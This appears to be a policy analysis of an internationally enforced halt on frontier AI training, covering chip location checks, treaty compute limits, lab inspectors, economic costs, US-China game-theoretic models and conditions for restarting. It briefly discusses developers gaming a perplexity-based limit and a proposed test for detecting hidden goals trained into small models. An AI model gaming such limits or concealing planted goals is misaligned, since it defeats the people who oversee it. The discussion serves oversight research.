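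Inspectors could check roughly where a chip is by having it answer a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. This would reveal that someone had shipped a chip from Texas to Shanghai, but not that they had moved it across town. An owner could also disconnect the chip, and inspectors would then have to check it in person.

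Registration doesn't stop a chip from training a model, so governments would also need to monitor how owners used their chips. Monitoring would be easier if the chips were at a limited number of sites. With 10,000 chips at each, the whole stock would fit into about 2,000 sites. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency applies its safeguards at about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. *We need a hardware moratorium now* calls controlling existing chips impractical because data centers are easy to hide, but that is mainly true of small ones.

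At a monitored site, inspectors could remove the fast network cables between servers. Nvidia usually sells H100s in servers of eight, with fast links inside, so each server could still run a medium-sized model. But a frontier training run across thousands of servers would be very slow. Removing the cables would cost little and could begin long before replacement chips were ready. However, a government that expelled the inspectors could reconnect the servers within weeks.

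The October report includes some version of these controls, since Krueger's 99.9% refers to chips that governments could locate and govern. The same equipment and inspectors would still be useful if countries later replaced the pause with a milder policy. According to *The Closing Window*, governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI development as to halt it.

### Limits on the size of training runs

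The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that would leave existing chips in use and restrict what people train on them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would apply these rules:

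- It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.
- Nobody could keep a group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, they would reach the two thresholds in:

- 10²² FLOP ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 18 days
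- 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 5 years

Someone with the largest group of chips permitted without monitoring could secretly do a training run that required approval, but would need years to reach the prohibited level.

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is 500 times smaller than the example run. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, would have exceeded it by factors of about four and five. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. They expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the limit more capable over time. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the example run in under six years. In the 110-fold case above, it would still fall short after ten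 years.

The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes violations harder to detect or that moves toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The coalition could also lower the thresholds, but not indefinitely. In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a forum post about their paper *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that every policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small to police. A commenter on the post adds that allowing inference makes monitoring harder, because inspectors can no longer treat all activity as suspicious.

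At the DealBook AGI panel in November, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". He was responding to a call for a pause from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). The objection seems exaggerated if the limit is 16 H100s, since monitoring would affect cloud companies, laboratories and some businesses but not households. It becomes more persuasive as algorithms improve. If they improved 110-fold in a decade, the limit would have to fall to about a seventh of an H100 to give the same protection, which is roughly the power of a high-end gaming graphics card. Governments would then have to choose between monitoring home computers and accepting more risk.

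Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty has other drawbacks. It would prevent some of the benefits of AI, cause losses for industry and financial markets, end the American lead in AI and risk exposing sensitive information during inspections. They also think it would create some opportunities for authoritarian control, though fewer than if AI development continued on its current path.

Combined with a production halt, the treaty's limits would cover old chips until countries retired them, and any they decided to keep. The October report also aims to stop the training of frontier models, but mainly by replacing the chips. The treaty would avoid the cost of replacing them, but countries would have to keep monitoring the old chips for as long as the treaty lasted.

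### Inspectors inside AI companies

Chip monitoring is poor at detecting better algorithms because a researcher can develop an important idea with very few chips. The whole-lab inspections that AI Frontiers proposes would address this gap. American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies could read research plans, see which experiments people had requested and ask what a team of AI agents was working on. They might learn of a new training method months before anyone used it in a large run.

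This is also the most intrusive of the measures, because it would monitor what people write and think about as well as what their machines do. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted less intrusive monitoring in 1987, when they agreed to ban their intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, each country could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The inspectors checked what left the factories but had no right to read the engineers' letters.

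An AI inspector who reads about a better training method could share it with their own country, so inspections could spread the knowledge that a pause is meant to hold back. A company would also have good reason to keep its best ideas out of its records. Governments could reduce this risk by using inspectors from neutral countries, or by letting foreign inspectors see an experiment's purpose but not its code. Under Larsen and Dean's less intrusive plan, an independent auditor would verify how each company divides its computing power. The auditor could do much of that from records of which jobs ran on which chips, but might miss a small experiment with a large effect.

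AI Frontiers' plan is separate from the October report, and governments would need to combine it with a search for secret teams working elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would search for hidden chips using intelligence agencies, power consumption records, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be especially useful against a secret team, since it would have to recruit from a fairly small group of experienced researchers, whose former colleagues might notice that they had stopped publishing.

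## What the halt would cost

A hard pause would interrupt one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) puts US spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. The consensus forecast is that the largest cloud companies alone will invest about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok 2026). *Financing the AI buildout* (Brookings 2026) estimates that the boom could need 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032.

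Much of this money goes to chip designers. Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $194 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, including about $31 billion from networking equipment.

The main economic argument for the hard pause is that AI companies would keep their customers, whereas a ban on all AI chips would cut off their income as existing chips wore out.

### Whether inference sales would fill the gap

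Nvidia's H20 shows that a chip with weak training performance can sell well. Phenomenal World (2025) describes it as extremely valuable for inference, and Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in one quarter of 2025.

The share of the market that would survive depends on how much already serves inference, and AI companies rarely publish how much of their computing power does. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a leading laboratory puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable and 5% into safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company uses only 19% for customers. Nvidia estimated in early 2024 that inference had brought in about 40% of its data-center revenue over the previous year.

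A simple formula gives chip revenue after the halt as a fraction of revenue before it:

- fraction kept = s × q × p

The revenue chip designers keep depends on the share of their sales that went to inference before the halt, how much inference capacity customers buy afterwards, and the price of each unit of capacity. If inference was 40% of sales and nothing else changes, designers keep 40% of their revenue. If inference-only chips halve the price, users benefit but designers keep only 20%, and customers would have to buy five times as much inference capacity as before the halt to restore the lost revenue.

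Replacing old chips would bring suppliers extra orders for a while. If 40% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count serve customers, companies would need to replace the equivalent of about 8 million H100s. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that US production in 2026 will equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. A B300 does about 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100, so making the replacements would take less than six months at that rate. At $30,000 per H100 equivalent, they would cost about $240 billion, less than a third of what the US now spends on data centers in a year. Buyers could afford that, but the orders wouldn't keep suppliers at their present size for long.

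The same estimate puts Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s. American companies would therefore give up at least 40 times as much production as Huawei.

The losses could be worse if designers had no permitted chips ready before the halt. They would have little to sell, and even a finished design would take about seven months to reach customers. At last year's rate, Nvidia would lose about $113 billion of data-center sales in that time. A competitor with an approved design already in production would meanwhile gain customers.

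TSMC would adjust more easily, because AI chips use only a small share of advanced logic production and other customers want the capacity. Chip designers who cancel orders could therefore have trouble getting capacity back later. CNAS describes how carmakers canceled chip orders early in the pandemic, found that factories had reallocated their capacity, and left expensive cars unfinished because they lacked chips costing a few dollars.

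Memory makers depend more on AI. If the permitted chips didn't need high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could switch to ordinary memory. But high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so the switch would greatly increase the supply of ordinary memory and push prices down, which would benefit people buying phones and computers.

For AI developers, the halt would remove a large expense. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that computing accounts for most of AI companies' spending. A developer that stopped training could be more profitable for a few years, until competitors' models caught up and forced it to cut prices. Each developer would also lose less from a shared halt than from stopping alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei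 calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Old chips and the debts behind them

The phase-out would destroy chips that companies bought recently. If the world's computing power doubles every seven months, the average chip is about ten months old. Cloud companies typically spread the cost of their equipment over about six years, so about 86% of the purchase price would still be on their books. For 20.2 million chips at $30,000 each, that is about $520 billion. Keeping the chips in use for three more years would reduce the loss to about $220 billion, but they could be used for secret training during that time.

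The market price of existing chips could rise or fall. A production halt would make them scarce, raising their price for as long as owners could legally train on them. Once training was illegal, old chips would have to compete on inference, where they are weakest. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that matching the performance of top American supercomputers with Nvidia's older H200 carries a cost premium of about 50% for training and one to five times for inference. If the treaty required owners to hand over their chips, the price would depend mostly on what governments paid for them.

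Lenders would share the losses. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as collateral, and a phase-out would make such collateral nearly worthless unless governments paid compensation. Cloud companies used to pay for most of their data centers out of profits, but in the third quarter of 2025 the largest technology companies for the first time invested more than they earned from operations, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. Morgan Stanley had earlier forecast that data centers would cost $2.9 trillion worldwide through 2028 and that companies would have to borrow about $1.5 trillion of it, Zawya reported.

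It is hard to tell who would lose most from a halt. According to Columbia Business School, the money for data centers increasingly comes from private credit firms, real estate companies and other outside investors, which spreads the risk through the financial system. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Data Centers* that these arrangements increase borrowing and make the risks harder to see, while protecting the credit ratings of the largest cloud companies.

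### What Furman's simulation implies

Furman's simulation suggests that the US economy could absorb the end of the boom fairly easily. It uses FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting since 1996. Furman added to the model the amount by which spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. This excess reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that the US imports 75% of this equipment and construction, and that the Federal Reserve adjusts interest rates in its usual way.

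By that quarter, the building boom alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Including the rise in AI-related stocks, the effects were about 0.6% and 0.3 points. They were small mainly because imports don't count toward US GDP. About 1 percentage point of the extra 1.3% was spent on imported equipment, so much of the loss from a halt would fall on exporters such as Taiwan and South Korea.

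In the model, a fall in spending lowers growth by about as much as an equal rise increases it. If the boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession".

Other figures make the economy look more dependent on AI. Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, as reported in *Data center investment drives US economy growth* (Hill, 2025). He did not conclude that growth would have vanished without the boom, because interest rates would probably have been lower. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, found that a broader group of investments, compared with its earlier trend, made GDP about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025.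 The IMF (2026) concluded that US GDP would have been "markedly weaker" without AI, but the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* rejects the claim that AI spending alone kept the country out of recession.

Furman simulated a boom rather than a ban on training chips. A hard pause would keep part of the spending, which should make the loss smaller, but it would also force companies to scrap equipment they had borrowed to buy. The simulation leaves out productivity gains from AI, so it doesn't measure the cost of losing them. The telecom boom of the late 1990s is a less reassuring guide than the model. Slok notes that it peaked at 1.2% of GDP, half the size of today's data-center boom, and that its collapse tipped the US into a mild recession.

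### A 28% fall in the stock market

An investor who blogs as Peter at Bayesian Investor estimated in May 2026 that an AI pause would immediately cut the S&P 500 by 27.8%. The estimate comes from a model of how investors would revise their expectations of growth and interest rates. In the main case, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their previous speed, and other high-performance computing slows by 15%. Some of the computing power freed from training moves to inference.

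| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier AI developers | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Companies outside AI | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

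The model's most important assumption is that, without a pause, GDP growth would rise gradually to 30% a year by 2040 and yearly AI revenue would reach about $200 trillion, more than the world economy produces today. Investors in 2027 already expect much of this, so most of what they would lose in a pause is profit that no company has yet earned. Anyone who expects slower growth from AI should expect a smaller loss.

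The model also gives a rough test of the argument that inference sales would soften the loss. If most of AI's near-term value comes from existing models, the fall is 22.2% instead of 27.8%. If AI is also less central to economic growth, the fall is 18.9%. Inference sales would offset only part of the loss because stock prices depend heavily on expected growth, which a pause on better models would reduce even if current sales continued.

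This model doesn't describe the hard pause either, because it has no phase-out of existing chips and its longest pause lasts four years. Lengthening the pause from one year to four increases the fall only from 27.5% to 29.6%, but investors would probably react more strongly to a decade-long pause.

A fall of this size would hurt the economy more than Furman's simulation suggests. By a common rule of thumb, American households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. If they bore the whole loss in the table, about $20 trillion, they would spend $600 billion less a year, or about 1.8% of GDP. The real effect would be smaller because foreigners own some of the shares and the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates.

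### Progress forgone and harm avoided

The greatest loss may be the progress that better models would have brought, including medicines that patients would have to wait for. If the pause made the world economy grow half a percentage point more slowly for ten years, the total loss would be about $33 trillion, assuming yearly output of about $120 trillion and ignoring other growth. If growth were a tenth of a point slower, the loss would be about $6.6 trillion. Economists have little evidence for choosing between these figures, because the models in question don't exist yet.

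Not all of that progress would help everyone. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) argue that automation raises productivity but reduces workers' share of income. Because workers spend most of what they earn, this could reduce demand and cause a slump. A hard pause would slow automation but not stop it, since companies could keep automating jobs with approved models.

The main benefit of a pause would be a lower risk of catastrophe. To compare that with the cost, suppose a catastrophe would end all economic activity. If people value future output at 2% less for each year of waiting, after allowing for growth, the world's future output is worth about $6,000 trillion today. A pause that cost $33 trillion would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.55 percentage points. If the discount were 5% a year, the threshold would be about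 1.4 points. Counting the lives that delayed medicines would have saved would raise the threshold, and counting the value of human lives beyond what they produce would lower it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a reduction in risk far above these thresholds. In its main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if the United States and China race, and 6.7% if both pause for two years while continuing safety research. With slower AI progress, the figures are 87% and 26.1%. These results depend largely on the assumption that unrestrained development by one country carries a 75% risk, though the paper also considers 25%. Someone who puts the risk at a small fraction of 1% would not think even a low-cost pause was worth it.

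A pause can also increase the risk if it starts too late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. It measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is the risk added up over time. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start of the period adds 0.028 to the hazard during the pause but removes 0.201 later, which makes avoiding a catastrophe about 19% more likely. A pause that starts after month 12.8 increases the risk.

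That benefit depends on computing power growing during the pause, so that developers spend less time at the most dangerous levels afterwards. Without that growth, a pause that teaches researchers nothing only prolongs exposure to existing models. A hard pause would shrink the stock of training-capable chips, so its benefit would have to come from what researchers learned about safety, but they need some of those chips for their experiments. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. By that estimate, a phase-out that left safety researchers without dedicated computing power would halve their rate of progress.

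## Getting states to agree, and ending the halt

In a hard pause, the United States would give up far more computing power than China, while China would lose its best chance of catching up. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI chips and American companies own most of the rest. If governments stopped production but left existing chips in use, that ratio would stay fixed until the halt ended.

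### What each country would give up

The phase-out could change the ratio, depending on how many chips each country retired. Suppose the United States starts with 15 million training-capable chips and China with 1 million. If each retires 95%, the United States keeps 750,000, enough for five example training runs at once. China keeps 50,000 and would need more than nine months for one run. A common ceiling of 50,000 would make them equal, but the United States would have to retire 99.7% of its chips. If both countries retired all their training-capable chips, they wouldn't have to negotiate a ratio.

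Chip exports before the halt would affect how much computing power each country has when it begins. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that the US should aim for a fixed advantage in computing power by tying the quality of the chips it exports to the quality of China's own. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, which would have roughly tripled their stock.

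Many in China already suspect that a slowdown is meant to keep the country behind. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese experts think both the Americans who want a slowdown and those who don't are trying to contain China. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a similar complaint about companies from some American critics, who say a slowdown could entrench the leading laboratories just as others try to catch up.

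### When two rivals would keep to a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each would most like to advance secretly while the other pauses. This is a harder case than the one in the October report, where the working group assumes that leaders prefer a joint pause.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a steady speed, the follower catches up after:

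- catch-up time = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a)

G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration δ is 10.6%, and diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first. There is less to copy as the gap narrows, so the follower takes 12 months to make up a six-month lead. (The full model also lets the follower's research speed up as it gains chips and better models.)

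Gan then gives each country the following values for the possible outcomes:

- both countries pause: 2.5
- one advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time: 3.2 for the cheater, 0.6 for the other
- both race: 1.0

If the other country discovers the secret program in time, it restarts its own, and the cheater gets only 1.0. With a probability P of timely discovery, cheating is worth 1.0P + 3.2(1 − P) on average, which is less than 2.5 once P exceeds about 32%. With a 12-month response window, inspectors can meet this standard even if they would take 31 months on average to find a secret program. The standard is low because it only makes cheating a bad bet, and at 32% a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

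A country will pay for monitoring only if the total cost is less than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, both countries can afford enough monitoring only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, so the longer a follower waits to cheat, the less time it needs to catch up. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months, one that waits a year needs 8.6, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the countries would no longer agree to pay for the monitoring they need.

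| Change to Gan's main example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research | Cannot start |

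The human inspectors that AI Frontiers proposes might lower the cost of monitoring. But Gan's figure for that cost is illustrative, so nobody can yet tell which row of the table would apply to the countries if they used inspectors.

The results also depend on the assumed values of the outcomes. These values imply a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan's simulation of AI development gives 80%. At 80%, a country that discovered the other cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. If unrestrained development is much less dangerous, the countries gain too little from pausing to justify monitoring, and the agreement fails almost at once.

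### What a production halt would change

Gan treats the growth of computing power as given and doesn't model a halt in chip production. The estimates in this part apply Gan's equations to such a halt, but they are not Gan's own results. They treat a threefold improvement in training methods as equivalent to tripling the number of chips. The scenarios for research during a halt come from the section on existing chips.

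| Training-capable chips | Training methods | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Double every six months (Gan's example) | No separate improvement | 19 months |
| Fixed | Improve threefold a year | About 2 years |
| Fixed | Improve 110-fold in a decade | About 4 years |
| Fixed | Improve 23-fold in a decade | About 6.5 years |
| Fixed | No improvement | No limit |
| 90% retired at the start | Improve 110-fold in a decade | About 10 years |

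If neither chips nor methods improve, the follower needs about 15 months to catch up, however late it starts cheating. If methods improve, there is a deadline again. A production halt alone would therefore fall short of the decade envisioned in the October report, unless research nearly stopped. Retiring most existing chips would make up the difference. *The Closing Window* would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or easier to train across many sites, which would also help the halt last longer.

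Gan finds that agreements are harder between equals, but the difficulty comes from how much the follower can compute, which a common ceiling on chips would reduce. If both countries kept 1% of the leader's present chips, a follower relying entirely on its own research would need about four years to make up a six-month lead.

These figures all assume that a cheating follower uses every chip it has. A secret program would probably use fewer, which would give the other country more time. Chips the follower hid before the phase-out would give the other country less time.

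### Where governments and companies stand

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a slowdown. On September 14, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. Qi reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium, arguing that the United States would lose its edge over China.

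Expectations for that month's summit between Trump and Xi Jinping were correspondingly modest. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement was unlikely but cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged the two governments to start by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and by sharing research.

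The talks have since produced no limits on AI, but Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which the two governments could do before deciding whether they wanted one.

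Amodei has said he would support a pause on frontier development if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and has warned against the United States delaying alone (*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Betz, December 7, 2026). A week earlier, he had called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The two statements are compatible if he doubts that anyone can meet the condition, which the hard pause is intended to do. Some of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* take a similar view, and one wrote that the idea "works only if it is done internationally". A policy expert quoted by Nolan said many signatories wanted the option to slow down rather than a pause.

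The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research before China agrees to do the same. Lifland argues that the United States should pause as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The group expects little from smaller steps. It estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

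Gan's model offers some support for pausing first. In the model, the leader could pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtook it, giving negotiators perhaps a year. Lifland and colleagues argue that a pause in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. But Gan's estimate depends heavily on how much the follower gains from the leader's work. If the follower kept pace entirely through its own research, negotiators would have about six months.

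### Using trade to bring China to a deal

The article *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

A rough calculation with Gan's numbers shows how such a threat could help the agreement last. If restricted trade would leave China 0.5 worse off on Gan's scale, whether it refused the agreement or broke it, inspectors would need only a 26% chance of catching a secret program in time, down from 32%. With chip production continuing, the agreement could then hold until about month 26 instead of month 19.

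The threat works only if China believes the United States would carry it out despite the harm to itself. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts the cost of a full break with the Chinese economy at more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over a decade. Throttling could be much narrower than a full break, but China could still retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes US technology controls as torn between making deals with China and strictly enforcing limits on chips, and predicts a mix of the two. A government that sometimes relaxes its controls to get a deal will find it harder to convince others that it would tighten them when doing so would badly hurt its own economy.

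Trade pressure also doesn't remove China's objection to second place; it only makes refusing more expensive. A common ceiling on training chips would make accepting more attractive, and the United States could offer one while applying trade pressure.

### Conditions for restarting

The simplest condition for ending the halt is a date. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. A date also discourages late cheating, because a follower that needs 15 months to catch up gains little by starting a secret program in the last 15 months of a pause. But if the follower expects governments to extend the pause, it has as much reason to cheat as before.

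Other proposals depend on progress in safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has suggested that developers observe common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think this would be good but less effective than other proposals, partly because developers can game the measure. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would score badly on ordinary text and so stay within the limit.

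The milestone is harder to define than the limit. Governments might require a blind test in which one team trains a hidden goal into each of 20 small models and another must find at least 19 of the goals. That standard would be clear, and researchers could attempt the test during the pause with few chips. Passing it would not show that the same methods work on a much stronger model, or on goals that nobody planted.

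In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement with broader conditions, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. These conditions are closer to what most people would want before restarting, but governments would have to choose whose opinions counted, and each could appoint scientists who shared its view.

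The two governments would also need a rule for deciding when to end the pause. If both had to approve a restart, either could prolong the pause indefinitely. If the pause lapsed unless both renewed it, the government more willing to race could demand concessions at every renewal.

### The rush once limits lift

If factories had kept making inference-only chips, they could ship the first new training chips about seven months after the decision to end the halt. At the rate of production estimated for 2026, American companies could then replace the world's present stock in about 14 more months. The recovery would take longer if the memory and packaging lines had closed.

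A reader commented on the AI Impacts blog that a pause might end in a rush, because computing power may be what limits AI progress and it will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models. Under a limit on training runs alone, developers would also accumulate chips. At Gan's rate of growth, they would have 16 times as many after two years, and could use them all for training as soon as the limit ended.

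The hard pause prevents that stockpile of chips, but it doesn't stop training methods from improving. Suppose methods become 23 to 110 times more efficient over a ten-year halt, and American companies then make as many chips in a year as they are expected to make in 2026, about 17 million H100-equivalents. With the improved methods, that year's chips could do 20 to 94 times as much training as today's entire stock can with today's methods.

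Governments could avoid such a jump by lifting the production limit in stages. To restore no more than today's effective training power in the first year, they would have to limit production to between about 180,000 and 880,000 H100-equivalents. They could raise the quota each year if newly trained models passed their safety tests, and enforce it with the inspectors and mask controls already in the factories. They would also have to divide the quota. American companies make far more computing power than Huawei, so China would have good reason to oppose lifting every limit at once.

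Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which adds up with each gain in capability. A slow restart prolongs the first danger, so it is safer only if researchers use the extra time to learn about safety.

### A pause that is slow to reverse

Once countries have retired their training chips, any country that left the treaty would have to wait months for new ones before it could train again. A limit on training runs alone would leave the chips in place, so if a new American president cancelled the treaty, companies could resume training the same day. Other governments would therefore find the hard pause easier to rely on, particularly if they doubted that the next administration would keep its predecessor's promises.

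The same delay could be a serious problem if another country cheated, because a government with no training chips couldn't respond quickly. In the version of Gan's model with fixed chips and no better methods, the follower needs 15 months to catch up, and the agreement requires a response window of 6.9 months. That gives the leader at most about eight months to restart, so a seven-month wait for chips would leave only about a month to spare. If the follower had retired 90% of its chips, it would need about 24 months to catch up, and the leader could take 17 months to restart. Any chips the follower had hidden would reduce that margin.

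Governments would have the same trouble if they ended the halt for a good reason, such as strong evidence that more capable models were safe, or a pandemic in which those models might speed up the search for a vaccine. They would have to wait most of a year for the first more capable model.

A reserve of training chips would shorten the delay. Each country could keep 145,000 chips under seal, guarded by inspectors from both countries, and use them only if the other broke the agreement. But a government that seized its own reserve could finish the example run in 100 days, so the reserve would bring back much of the danger that the phase-out removed. Storing the chips in a neutral country would make them harder to seize, but a government that had just discovered cheating might not trust the neutral country to release them in time.
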